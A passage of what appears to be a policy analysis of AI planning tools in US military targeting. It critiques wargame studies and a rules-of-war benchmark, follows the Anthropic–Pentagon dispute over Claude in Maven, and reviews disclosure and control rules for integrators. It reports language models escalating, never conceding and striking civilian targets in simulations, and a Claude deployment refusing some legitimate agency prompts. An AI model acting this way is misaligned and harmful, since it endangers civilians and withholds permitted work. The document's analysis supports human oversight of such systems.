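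But the 25% figure doesn't measure the effect of a threat, because some opponents would have de-escalated anyway and others were in crises that were already getting worse, which is when leaders tend to make threats. To measure deterrence, Payne would have needed matching games in which the same side made no threat.

The simulation's rules also discouraged backing down, because the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory and a concession almost always lost it. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. Payne finds this alarming, but it may partly reflect what the game rewarded. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, even a threat to destroy cities had no more effect on territory than a much milder nuclear threat, so an agent that ignored it risked little under the game's scoring.

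A military simulator that understates the effect of retaliation would have the same flaw. A model that learned from the simulator's results would appear reckless, although the main fault would be in the scoring rule.

### Knowing the rules

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether models know the rules for using force, which Drinkall's prompts did not test. The benchmark has 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, Marine Corps training material on rules of engagement, and the military's ethics regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from passages of these texts, and people checked them. The twelve categories include harm to civilians, the treatment of prisoners and honest reporting.

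Scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. (The paper counts 21 models, but its results table lists 20.) Guessing among the three answer choices would score about 33%. Models did worst on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Refusal rates were 1.7% or less, but reviewers had screened the questions for violence to avoid triggering safety filters. The low rates therefore do not contradict the complaints that led Scale to retrain Llama.

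One sample question concerns an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and only with feasible precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian death makes the attack unlawful, and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A planning tool has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but a model can answer this question correctly without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

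GPT-4o shared the top score on this test, but in about a third of Drinkall's simulations using the model, at least one of the countries it played attacked a civilian target. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, and six agents over 14 days have many more chances to break a rule than one model answering one question. The most likely explanation is that the model can identify the rule when asked about it, but does not reliably apply it when the prompt doesn't mention it. An integrator might fix part of this by putting the rule in the system prompt.

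Johns and colleagues say that a good score is not evidence of readiness for autonomous use, and that the test does not cover long-term planning, deception or unreliable sensor data. They also propose the test as a gate for defense purchases. A program office could use it to reject a model that scores 81%, but would learn almost nothing about the wrapper, so the test would do little to distinguish between two products built on the same model.

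### A test that would isolate the wrapper

An integrator could reasonably object that none of these experiments tested a fielded product. Its system might add legal guidance, a no-strike list and human review, which should reduce harm. It might also add fine-tuning against refusals or instructions to prioritize speed, which could increase harm. The experiments therefore do not show whether real products are safer or more dangerous than the models alone. They did not test the models alone either, because the researchers wrapped each model in prompts, menus and summaries, and the results reflect that wrapper as well as the model.

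To separate the two, researchers would keep the model and the scenarios the same and change one part of the wrapper at a time. Let $Y(m,w,s)$ be the average number of civilian strikes with model $m$, wrapper $w$ and scenario $s$. The effect of replacing wrapper $w_0$ with $w_1$, averaged over $n$ scenarios, is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\big[\,Y(m,w_1,s) - Y(m,w_0,s)\,\big]$$

Repeating this with a second model would show whether the effect depends on the model. Drinkall's simulation would be a convenient starting point, with versions like these:

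| Change to Drinkall's wrapper | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| None, run a second time | Variation through chance |
| Same instructions in different words | Sensitivity to wording that nobody intended to matter |
| A casualty estimate beside each strike | The effect of making a cost visible as a number |
| A sentence on how heavily civilian deaths count | Whether the model adopts a weight on request |
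| The law on attacking civilians in the system prompt | Whether the model applies a rule that it can already identify |
| Fewer strikes and more peaceful actions on the list | The effect of the menu |
| No count of the days remaining | The effect of the deadline |

This would take many more runs than the published studies had. Suppose a new wrapper halves GPT-4o's breach rate, from a third to a sixth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 105 simulations with each wrapper. Drinkall had 30 for each model.

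A test of deterrence would need a second comparison. Half of the simulations would include a threat of retaliation from the adversary and half would not, and in each half, the wrapper would pass on data about retaliation in some runs and withhold it in others. For each wrapper, the effect of the threat is

$$D_w = P(\text{strike} \mid \text{no threat}, w) - P(\text{strike} \mid \text{threat}, w)$$

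In the worked example, $D_w$ is 1 for the complete wrapper, because the threat changes the recommendation from a strike to jamming. It is 0 for the wrapper without retaliation data. The difference is the deterrence lost by omitting that data. No published experiment appears to have measured this difference with language models.

Although the scenarios would still be artificial, they could help show whether a particular sentence in the prompt changes a system's recommendation, provided that they resemble the staff's actual work. They would be less useful for estimating how often the system would recommend an unlawful strike in a real war. An integrator or a program office could use past exercises and the product's real prompts, which outside researchers do not have.

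Results also go out of date when the integrator replaces the model. The figures from Drinkall and from Jensen and colleagues already describe models that few integrators would choose today, and Payne expected newer versions to soon overtake the ones in his games. Automatic retests after each update, like those the Army could run on its network, would keep results more current than a published paper can. The military could also include officers in the test and record which plan they approve after seeing each version's ranking, since a changed recommendation matters much less if experienced staff reject it.

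## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over Claude

A dispute with Anthropic over who sets the limits on a military AI agent led the Pentagon to replace the main language model inside Maven in 2026, while keeping Palantir's software around it. Researchers would like to compare models this way, with the surrounding software unchanged, but the Pentagon published no results. The lawsuits that followed contain unusually detailed evidence about what a developer can see and change once its model runs on a classified network.

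### Limits in the model and limits in the contract

US intelligence and defense agencies started using Claude in November 2024 through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a March 2026 court decision. Amazon Web Services hosted Palantir's platform. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

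Anthropic restricts Claude through training, monitoring and a usage policy. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how these worked in Claude Gov. The monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. (The commentator thezvi had instead described filters in Claude Gov that could block requests.) The usage policy is only a contract, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing, and Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

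The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to this policy, so the military was using an agent under terms its suppliers had settled between them. By January 2026 the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Neither prohibition would have stopped Claude from ranking strikes on the supply road for a planner who makes the final decision. The dispute was about which jobs an agent may do, and as far as the public record shows, nobody argued about how much weight it should give civilian harm while doing them.

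Claude's limits had already hindered some government work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. The government later cited the episode as a reason for distrust, but Lin found no evidence that the agency had been dissatisfied with the outcome.

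### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed it and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

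Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not safe to use for lethal autonomous warfare or surveillance. He said it was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

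Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, compares Anthropic with the maker of a fighter jet. The maker might warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G force, but it would not ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. This is a good objection to Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous warfare, because Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails and could have shared that knowledge as a warning. The comparison works less well for surveillance, because Anthropic objected to the purpose as well as to the model's reliability. A company has no special authority over what the law should allow, but it can decline to sell for a purpose it opposes. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

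The Pentagon's better argument concerned timing. Military planners told Albergotti they feared relying on a company like Palantir and then discovering during an operation that some requirement prevented them from using its product. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility, but if a commander has to call a supplier during a battle, the supplier has some authority, even if it always says yes. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

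### Anthropic's question to Palantir

In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the raid, but NPR could not confirm this, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). Albergotti writes that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the operation but played no meaningful role.

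Soon afterwards, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular meetings. A senior defense official told Albergotti that the Palantir executive took this as disapproval, worried that Anthropic might resist its model's use in a military operation, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false. Its spokesman said the company had not expressed concerns to any industry partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

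The court record does not settle which account is right. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned the use of the technology in an operation. He did not name Palantir or Venezuela in the passages Lin discusses, though the description fits. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive was questioning Claude's ability to do the task, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use. Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against his company, that Anthropic had no objection.

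Whatever the official meant, Palantir could influence how its supplier and its customer saw each other. Anthropic could not see what Claude was doing, so it had reason to ask Palantir. Palantir reported the question to the Pentagon, along with its own interpretation. Michael then listed the questioning in the Pentagon's risk assessment as one reason to treat Anthropic as a threat. There is no evidence that Palantir wanted this outcome, and a contractor that suspects a supplier might withdraw during an operation should tell its customer.

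### The break of February 27

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

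Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for the ban on commercial activity.

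The war with Iran began the following day, while Claude was still in Maven. Michael finished the risk assessment on March 2, and the formal designation came on March 3. On March 4 he emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What each party could see and change

Anthropic sued on March 9. Its case depended partly on showing that it could not control Claude once the model was running on the Pentagon's systems. At a hearing in March, Anthropic's lawyer said that the company could not alter the model or anyone's access to it, and the government's lawyer did not dispute this, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Anthropic later told the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

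Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, said in a declaration that a deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. Before each new model goes into use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

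| | What it could see | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Feedback that the Pentagon chose to pass on, but no prompts or risk scores | Nothing in a deployed model; it could only offer a new one |
| Palantir | Not established in court, but probably much of the configuration, since it operates Maven | The software around the model, within its contract |
| The Pentagon | Its own tests and prompts, and any records kept on its systems | Which models it uses, when a new one enters service, and the contracts |

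The government's account of the danger changed during the case. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, on March 24, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, according to Lin's order, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivery to make it follow the company's own views on morality and policy.

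This is an accusation that Anthropic could become a hidden principal. It is reasonable in principle, because a developer chooses a model's values during training, and a bias that appears only in rare situations could escape a test. But the government offered no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to, or that the Pentagon's tests would miss it. Anthropic had also stated its two limits openly and argued about them for months.

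Lin observed that many defense technology vendors could slip an unwanted function into an update. An integrator has more opportunities to do this than a model developer. Anthropic has to hand over a complete new model and wait for the Pentagon to test it, while the supplier of a platform like Maven can change a prompt, a data connection or a ranking rule in one part of a running system. Nothing suggests that Palantir has misused this access. But if the problem is "black box" software from a supplier with its own views, as Michael's memo suggests, the Pentagon should apply the same standard to the integrator's software around the model.

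### Contradictory rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to pause the designation under the other law. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic therefore remained excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported.

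On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She held that this means covert acts, not an open position in a contract negotiation. She also cited the government's own behavior, including Michael's friendly email and its later talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

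The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25. It upheld the other designation by two votes to one and found that the defense secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The second law mentions suppliers that may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took this phrase to include arranging, operating or controlling a product, so a supplier's motives do not matter.

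The two courts were interpreting different texts, but the contrast matters for integrators. Under Lin's reading, a supplier that openly declares a limit is not a supply chain risk, whereas disclosure may not help under the majority's reading because the problem is the supplier's control. Anthropic complains that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor". If so, it might reach an integrator, which arranges and operates far more of a military system than a developer does. That would give the Pentagon a powerful threat against a company like Palantir, but it would give suppliers a reason to say less about the limits they build in.

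The case is still open. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

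### Taking Claude out of Maven

Reuters reported that Maven used many prompts and workflows that were built with Claude and would need to be rebuilt. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The six months ran out in late August, but the department kept using Claude. On October 5 a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. The official was responding to a question from the BBC, whose sources had said that Claude was still in wide use and that, as recently as the week before, the department had used it for intelligence analysis and in operations against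 Iran. People familiar with Maven said that users fed data from it into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, and that officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

Lauren Kahn, a former US defense official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay shows "these things are not just plug and play". That probably explains part of the delay. Lin's orders may also have slowed the removal, and commanders in a war had good reason to keep a tool that worked.

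Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, however, said on CBS on October 11 that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, as successors. Sankar did not name any one model as Claude's replacement in Maven. He said that users who build AI applications choose the models themselves, so two headquarters could be running different ones.

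### Testing the claim of no operational impact

Sankar could have meant that Maven never went down, or that staff worked as fast as before. Palantir would know both. It is much harder to know whether the system still recommends the same plans. Palantir also has a commercial interest in the answer, since Sankar credits the ability to switch models with driving the company's growth.

The number of strikes would not show whether recommendations in individual cases had changed. Suppose that Claude and its successor each recommend a strike in 300 of the same 1,000 cases, but both recommend one in only 240. The successor has then dropped 60 of Claude's strike recommendations and added 60 others, changing the recommendation in 120 cases.

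A proper test would give both models the same archived requests. Models also vary from one run to the next, so the test has to allow for that. Let $D_{AB}$ be the share of requests on which a run of Claude and a run of its successor recommend different options, and let $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ be the shares on which two runs of the same model differ. The change due to the swap is then

$$\Delta = D_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{AA} + D_{BB})$$

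With enough runs, $\Delta$ is zero only if each model recommends every option as often as the other does on every request. If the two models disagree on 12% of requests, but two runs of Claude disagree on 5% and two runs of its successor on 7%, $\Delta$ is 6 percentage points. Officers would then have to judge whether the new recommendations in the changed cases are better or worse.

A small test could also miss rare changes. Leaving chance variation aside, if none of 300 requests produces a different recommendation, the true rate of change could still be about 1%, or about ten different recommendations over 1,000 strikes.

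The rebuilt prompts complicate the comparison further. Let $Y(m,w)$ be the average civilian harm expected from the plans that model $m$ recommends with wrapper $w$. The total change from the old model and wrapper ($m_0$, $w_0$) to the new ones ($m_1$, $w_1$) has two parts:

$$Y(m_1,w_1) - Y(m_0,w_0) = \big[Y(m_1,w_0) - Y(m_0,w_0)\big] + \big[Y(m_1,w_1) - Y(m_1,w_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new model with the old prompts, and the second is the effect of rewriting the prompts. If the new model raised expected harm from 1.0 to 1.4 and better prompts brought it back to 1.0, Sankar would be right that nothing had changed overall. But harm would have returned to 1.0 only because someone rewrote the prompts, so that person would have had a large influence on the result.

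The Pentagon may already have some of this evidence, since it tests new models against baselines before using them, but no results for Claude's successors appear to be public. The Pentagon would need a stored copy of Claude, or at least Claude's saved answers to past requests, to run the full comparison now. A stored copy would still be valid because the model does not change on its own. In March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, and it is not known whether the order allowed an exception for testing.

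In the same interview, Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the planning time per strike fell from about four person-hours to about 14 seconds. Other people may still review the targets, and Sankar insists that AI does not pick them. But a planner working at that speed is unlikely to notice if a new model ranks the options differently.

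### Palantir's staying power and the state's

The swap is some evidence that the integrator's influence outlasts the developer's, because Palantir's software stayed when Claude was removed after almost two years. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a customised application. They did not explain how they measure this, and Palantir would benefit if customers thought the models mattered little. A small component can also have a large effect if it ranks the plans. Even so, the next model in Maven will work with the objects, permissions and screens already in place.

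But Trump and Hegseth, not Palantir, decided to remove Claude, and Palantir had to comply or risk its own contracts. Palantir says it does not try to control how the US government uses its technology, so the government may never need to put the same pressure on Palantir. If it did, a threat to drop Palantir would be harder to carry out. The Pentagon needed just over seven months to remove Claude even though several other companies were ready to supply a language model, and it has no obvious second supplier for Maven.

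The power to expel a supplier is also a crude way to control what an agent recommends. The Pentagon used it to get rid of two restrictions it could read in a contract. But it would have to discover a low weight on civilian harm or a missing data feed before it could object.

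## Rules and proposals for making the wrapper visible to the state

A government that suspects a system lacks a data feed or gives little weight to civilian harm can ask the integrator for documents, test the system, or take over the software around the model. American officials already have some of these powers. But the most detailed disclosure rules exempt military planning systems, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons probably doesn't cover software that only makes recommendations.

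### Weapons policy and planning software

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, sets the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It binds the armed forces and applies to contractors only through military buyers' requirements. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must pass reviews of whether they let commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force. The directive also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for auditable methods and data sources. A reviewer could use that principle to ask about any of an integrator's settings, from the prompt to the ranking rule.

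The directive clearly covers a drone that chooses its own target, but it probably doesn't cover software that ranks three plans for an officer, even if the officer accepts nearly everything it proposes. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg via NDTV). Tan (2026) says in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the term "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, and calls for an update rather than an overhaul.

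The directive may change soon. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. In early June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive since. A new directive could extend the reviews to software that proposes or ranks targets.

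Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 covers planning software and binds the officials who write the Pentagon's AI contracts. But its "all lawful uses" language only stops suppliers from forbidding lawful uses, so a contract can comply even if nobody in government has read the system's ranking rule.

Congress has mostly asked for reports. The fiscal 2024 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act requires a Pentagon team to assess and oversee AI models. None of these provisions appears to require an integrator to hand over a prompt, though the team could ask for one if its assessments covered the wrapper. Congress could also withhold money, as it proposed to do with the Army's battlefield network, until the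 Pentagon had a list of the costs and weights in a planning tool.

### The White House budget office's memo

The most explicit disclosure provisions for wrappers are in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memo M-26-04 from the White House budget office (OMB). OMB wrote it to carry out President Trump's order against "woke" AI, so it addresses ideological bias rather than military judgment.

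The memo requires agencies buying a language model to request its usage policy, a summary of its training and risks, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also request the system prompts and the kinds of output that filters block. If the vendor did not develop the model, agencies can request a description of the controls the vendor added, "e.g., classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters". The memo names software integrators and platform operators, and it requires agencies to request information even when the model comes inside another product.

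An agency that used all of these options would see an instruction to prefer the fastest plan. It would also learn that a company like Scale had fine-tuned the model, but the memo's list of things to request doesn't include the training examples, the connected databases, or the ordinary code that ranks the results. An agency might argue that ranking code is a control that modifies the model's output, but a vendor could reasonably disagree.

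None of this is mandatory for national security systems, for which OMB only encourages agencies to apply the memo "to the extent practicable". The legal definition covers systems used for intelligence work or the command and control of military forces, so Maven and Thunderforge almost certainly qualify, though routine office work on GenAI.mil might not. For exempt systems, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy and Directive 3000.09. That directive applies to weapons, so a planning tool exempt from the memo because of its military use could fall outside the directive too.

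Even where the memo applies, Hickok (2026) criticizes it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Trump's order bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. A similar rule for military judgments would be useful. Under it, an integrator could reduce the weight a system gives to civilian harm by three quarters, but only if the planner could see the reduction.

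### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use to make purchases. In 2026 it circulated two drafts of a clause on language models, then issued a final version on September 28 that took effect on October 19. The clause binds contractors when GSA buys a system that has a language model as a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it.

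Holland & Knight, in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), expected the June draft to apply across GSA's governmentwide contracts. Military offices can order through some of these contracts, so the clause could apply to a military purchase. But the Pentagon itself awarded the main contracts for Maven, Thunderforge and Lattice, so the clause probably applies to none of them.

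The June draft would have treated integrators as a separate group with duties of their own. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it defined them as companies that adapt a model to a particular use through means such as system prompts, retrieval sources and guardrails. It also would have banned contractors from introducing partisan or ideological bias through any of these settings. The final clause still mentions integrators but no longer defines them, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). It replaces the ban with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity.

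Several of the remaining provisions would help a buyer examine a planning tool:

- **Recorded steps.** If the system retrieves documents or takes other intermediate steps, users and administrators must be able to see a summary of the steps it records, as MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains. A planner might then notice that the agent never searched for information about retaliation.
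- **Testing.** The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Those factors could include how the model responds to civilian harm, though a vendor might object to a test of the whole product.
- **Acknowledging uncertainty.** The model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. A buyer could use this to insist that a missing retaliation estimate appear as "no data" and not as zero.
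- **Notice of changes.** Contractors must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a language model, according to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). They have seven days to report a change that materially weakens guardrails, worsens performance or increases bias.

The seven-day rule depends on the contractor's own judgment. An engineer who raised the value of speed in a pairing program might consider the change an improvement and see nothing to report.

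The clause could also destroy evidence. When a contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data and custom developments, including fine-tuned models and search indexes, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. This protects secrets, but an investigator could not later rerun a recommendation because the system would no longer exist. For a system used in targeting, the officer should probably order that a sealed copy be kept.

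### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Palantir's Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Neither Anduril nor Scale AI signed, though Meta, which owns part of Scale, did. When officials met the signatories on December 3, the White House named the same six companies, listing SpaceX in place of xAI, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

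The accord is voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. The auditors are due by the end of December and the first board reviews by the end of January 2027. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or test method. The controls focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without authorization.

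Even strict compliance with the accord would reveal little about a military wrapper. Anthropic's auditor could examine how Claude behaves in Anthropic's own tests, but Anthropic could not see the prompts used in Claude's classified deployment. An auditor inside Palantir could see more, and Palantir could plausibly join as a deployer because the accord addresses companies that develop and deploy frontier models.

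The last column of this table is an inference from the provisions.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it reach military planning systems? | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Only if they count as part of a weapon | Possibly any setting, if a reviewer asks |
| January 2026 strategy memo | The Pentagon | Yes | None through its "all lawful uses" language |
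| Defense authorization acts | The Pentagon | Partly | None directly |
| M-26-04 | Federal agencies | Only by encouragement | Prompts and the fact of fine-tuning, on request; probably not the training set, missing data or ranking rule |
| GSA clause | Contractors selling through GSA | Only through GSA purchases | Some missing data, through recorded steps; prompts and ranking rules only indirectly; no training set |
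| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Not through any of the three integrators | None to the state |

### Decision sovereignty

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose changing who owns the software around the model. Writing in response to the Anthropic dispute, they define decision sovereignty as the state's control over six parts of an AI-supported decision. The third column applies their list to a layer that an integrator has built for the state.

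| Control | What the state decides | How the integrator could still influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | By choosing how the software labels an output |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer gets a task | By writing the routing program |
| Version | When to replace a model or go back to an old one | By updating the software around an unchanged model |
| Constraint | Refusals, limits on use, and when to call in a superior | By choosing how the software measures harm |
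| Audit | What the logs contain and who can review them | By deciding which steps the software records |
| Action | Who gives final approval | By composing the list of options |

Their argument starts from the ways a supplier can gain influence without giving orders or having bad intent. It can build restrictions into a model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or leave the customer unable to work out why an answer is missing. Military staff may also gradually adapt their expectations to what the product does well.

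Wei and Shu want commercial models to be replaceable parts. The models would return structured analysis, never commands, to a state-owned layer. That layer would choose the model, check its output against the state's rules, send difficult cases to a human, and log the model version, the prompt and every intervention. Only an authorized person could turn a recommendation into action.

In the supply road example, such a layer could do some good. A rule against ranking plans without retaliation data would send the case to an officer instead of recommending the night strike. A limit on civilian harm would exclude the heavy strike even if the model underweighted that harm.

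The main objection to Wei and Shu's proposal is that it guards against the supplier of the model, but the state-owned layer may come from an integrator. Much of what they describe resembles what Palantir already sells, including connections to several models, approval steps and audit records. The state could formally own all of this and still depend on Palantir to explain and change it. Wei and Shu observe that human oversight becomes fragile when an outsider controls the available options and defaults. This applies to an integrator at least as much as to a model developer.

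They also propose a test of sovereignty: whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. Maven more or less passed this test for its main language model, since the Pentagon replaced Claude, though slowly, but nobody has tried to replace Palantir.

The six controls also don't cover which consequences a system counts or how heavily it weighs them. A state could choose the model, own the logs and approve every strike, and still work from a ranking that gives civilian harm a quarter of its proper weight. Making models replaceable could even prolong an omission. Wei and Shu want every model's output converted into a common format, so that changing models does not disrupt the rest of the system. If that format has no field for retaliation, the conversion will drop each new model's warning about it.

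One partial answer is to divide the work so that the company writing the ranking software doesn't also write the log or the rules that check it. This would make faults harder to hide, but it would also add interfaces that can break, and military users value Maven largely because everything is in one place. The state could also have its own engineers build the layer, if it can hire and keep enough of them.

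Wei and Shu acknowledge that their argument is conceptual and untested. They suggest measuring how well a system survives a change of supplier and whether its logs stay complete. Their paper is a public outline of a proprietary design called the Energetic Paradigm, and Shu's listed affiliation is an institute of that name. A state that bought the full version would need to ask its supplier the same questions about hidden settings.

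### What each remedy would catch

The worked example contains three faults that a remedy might catch: missing retaliation data, civilian harm given a quarter weight, and a tool that offers only strikes as options.

| Remedy | No retaliation data | Civilian harm at a quarter weight | Only strikes on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of prompts | Only if the prompt lists the data sources | Only if the prompt sets the weight | If the prompt lists the tools |
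| List of costs and weights | If it shows which costs have data | If ordinary software computes the score | No |
| Paired tests with one cost removed | Yes, in well-chosen cases | Yes, in well-chosen cases | No |
| Version logs | If the data was once connected | If someone lowered the weight later | If someone removed jamming later |
| Government ownership of configuration | Only if officials check | Only if officials check | Only if officials check |

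A list of costs and weights would be the easiest remedy for a busy program office to use. But if the language model ranks the plans itself, there may be no list to publish, and the models that Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested were poor at describing their own weights.

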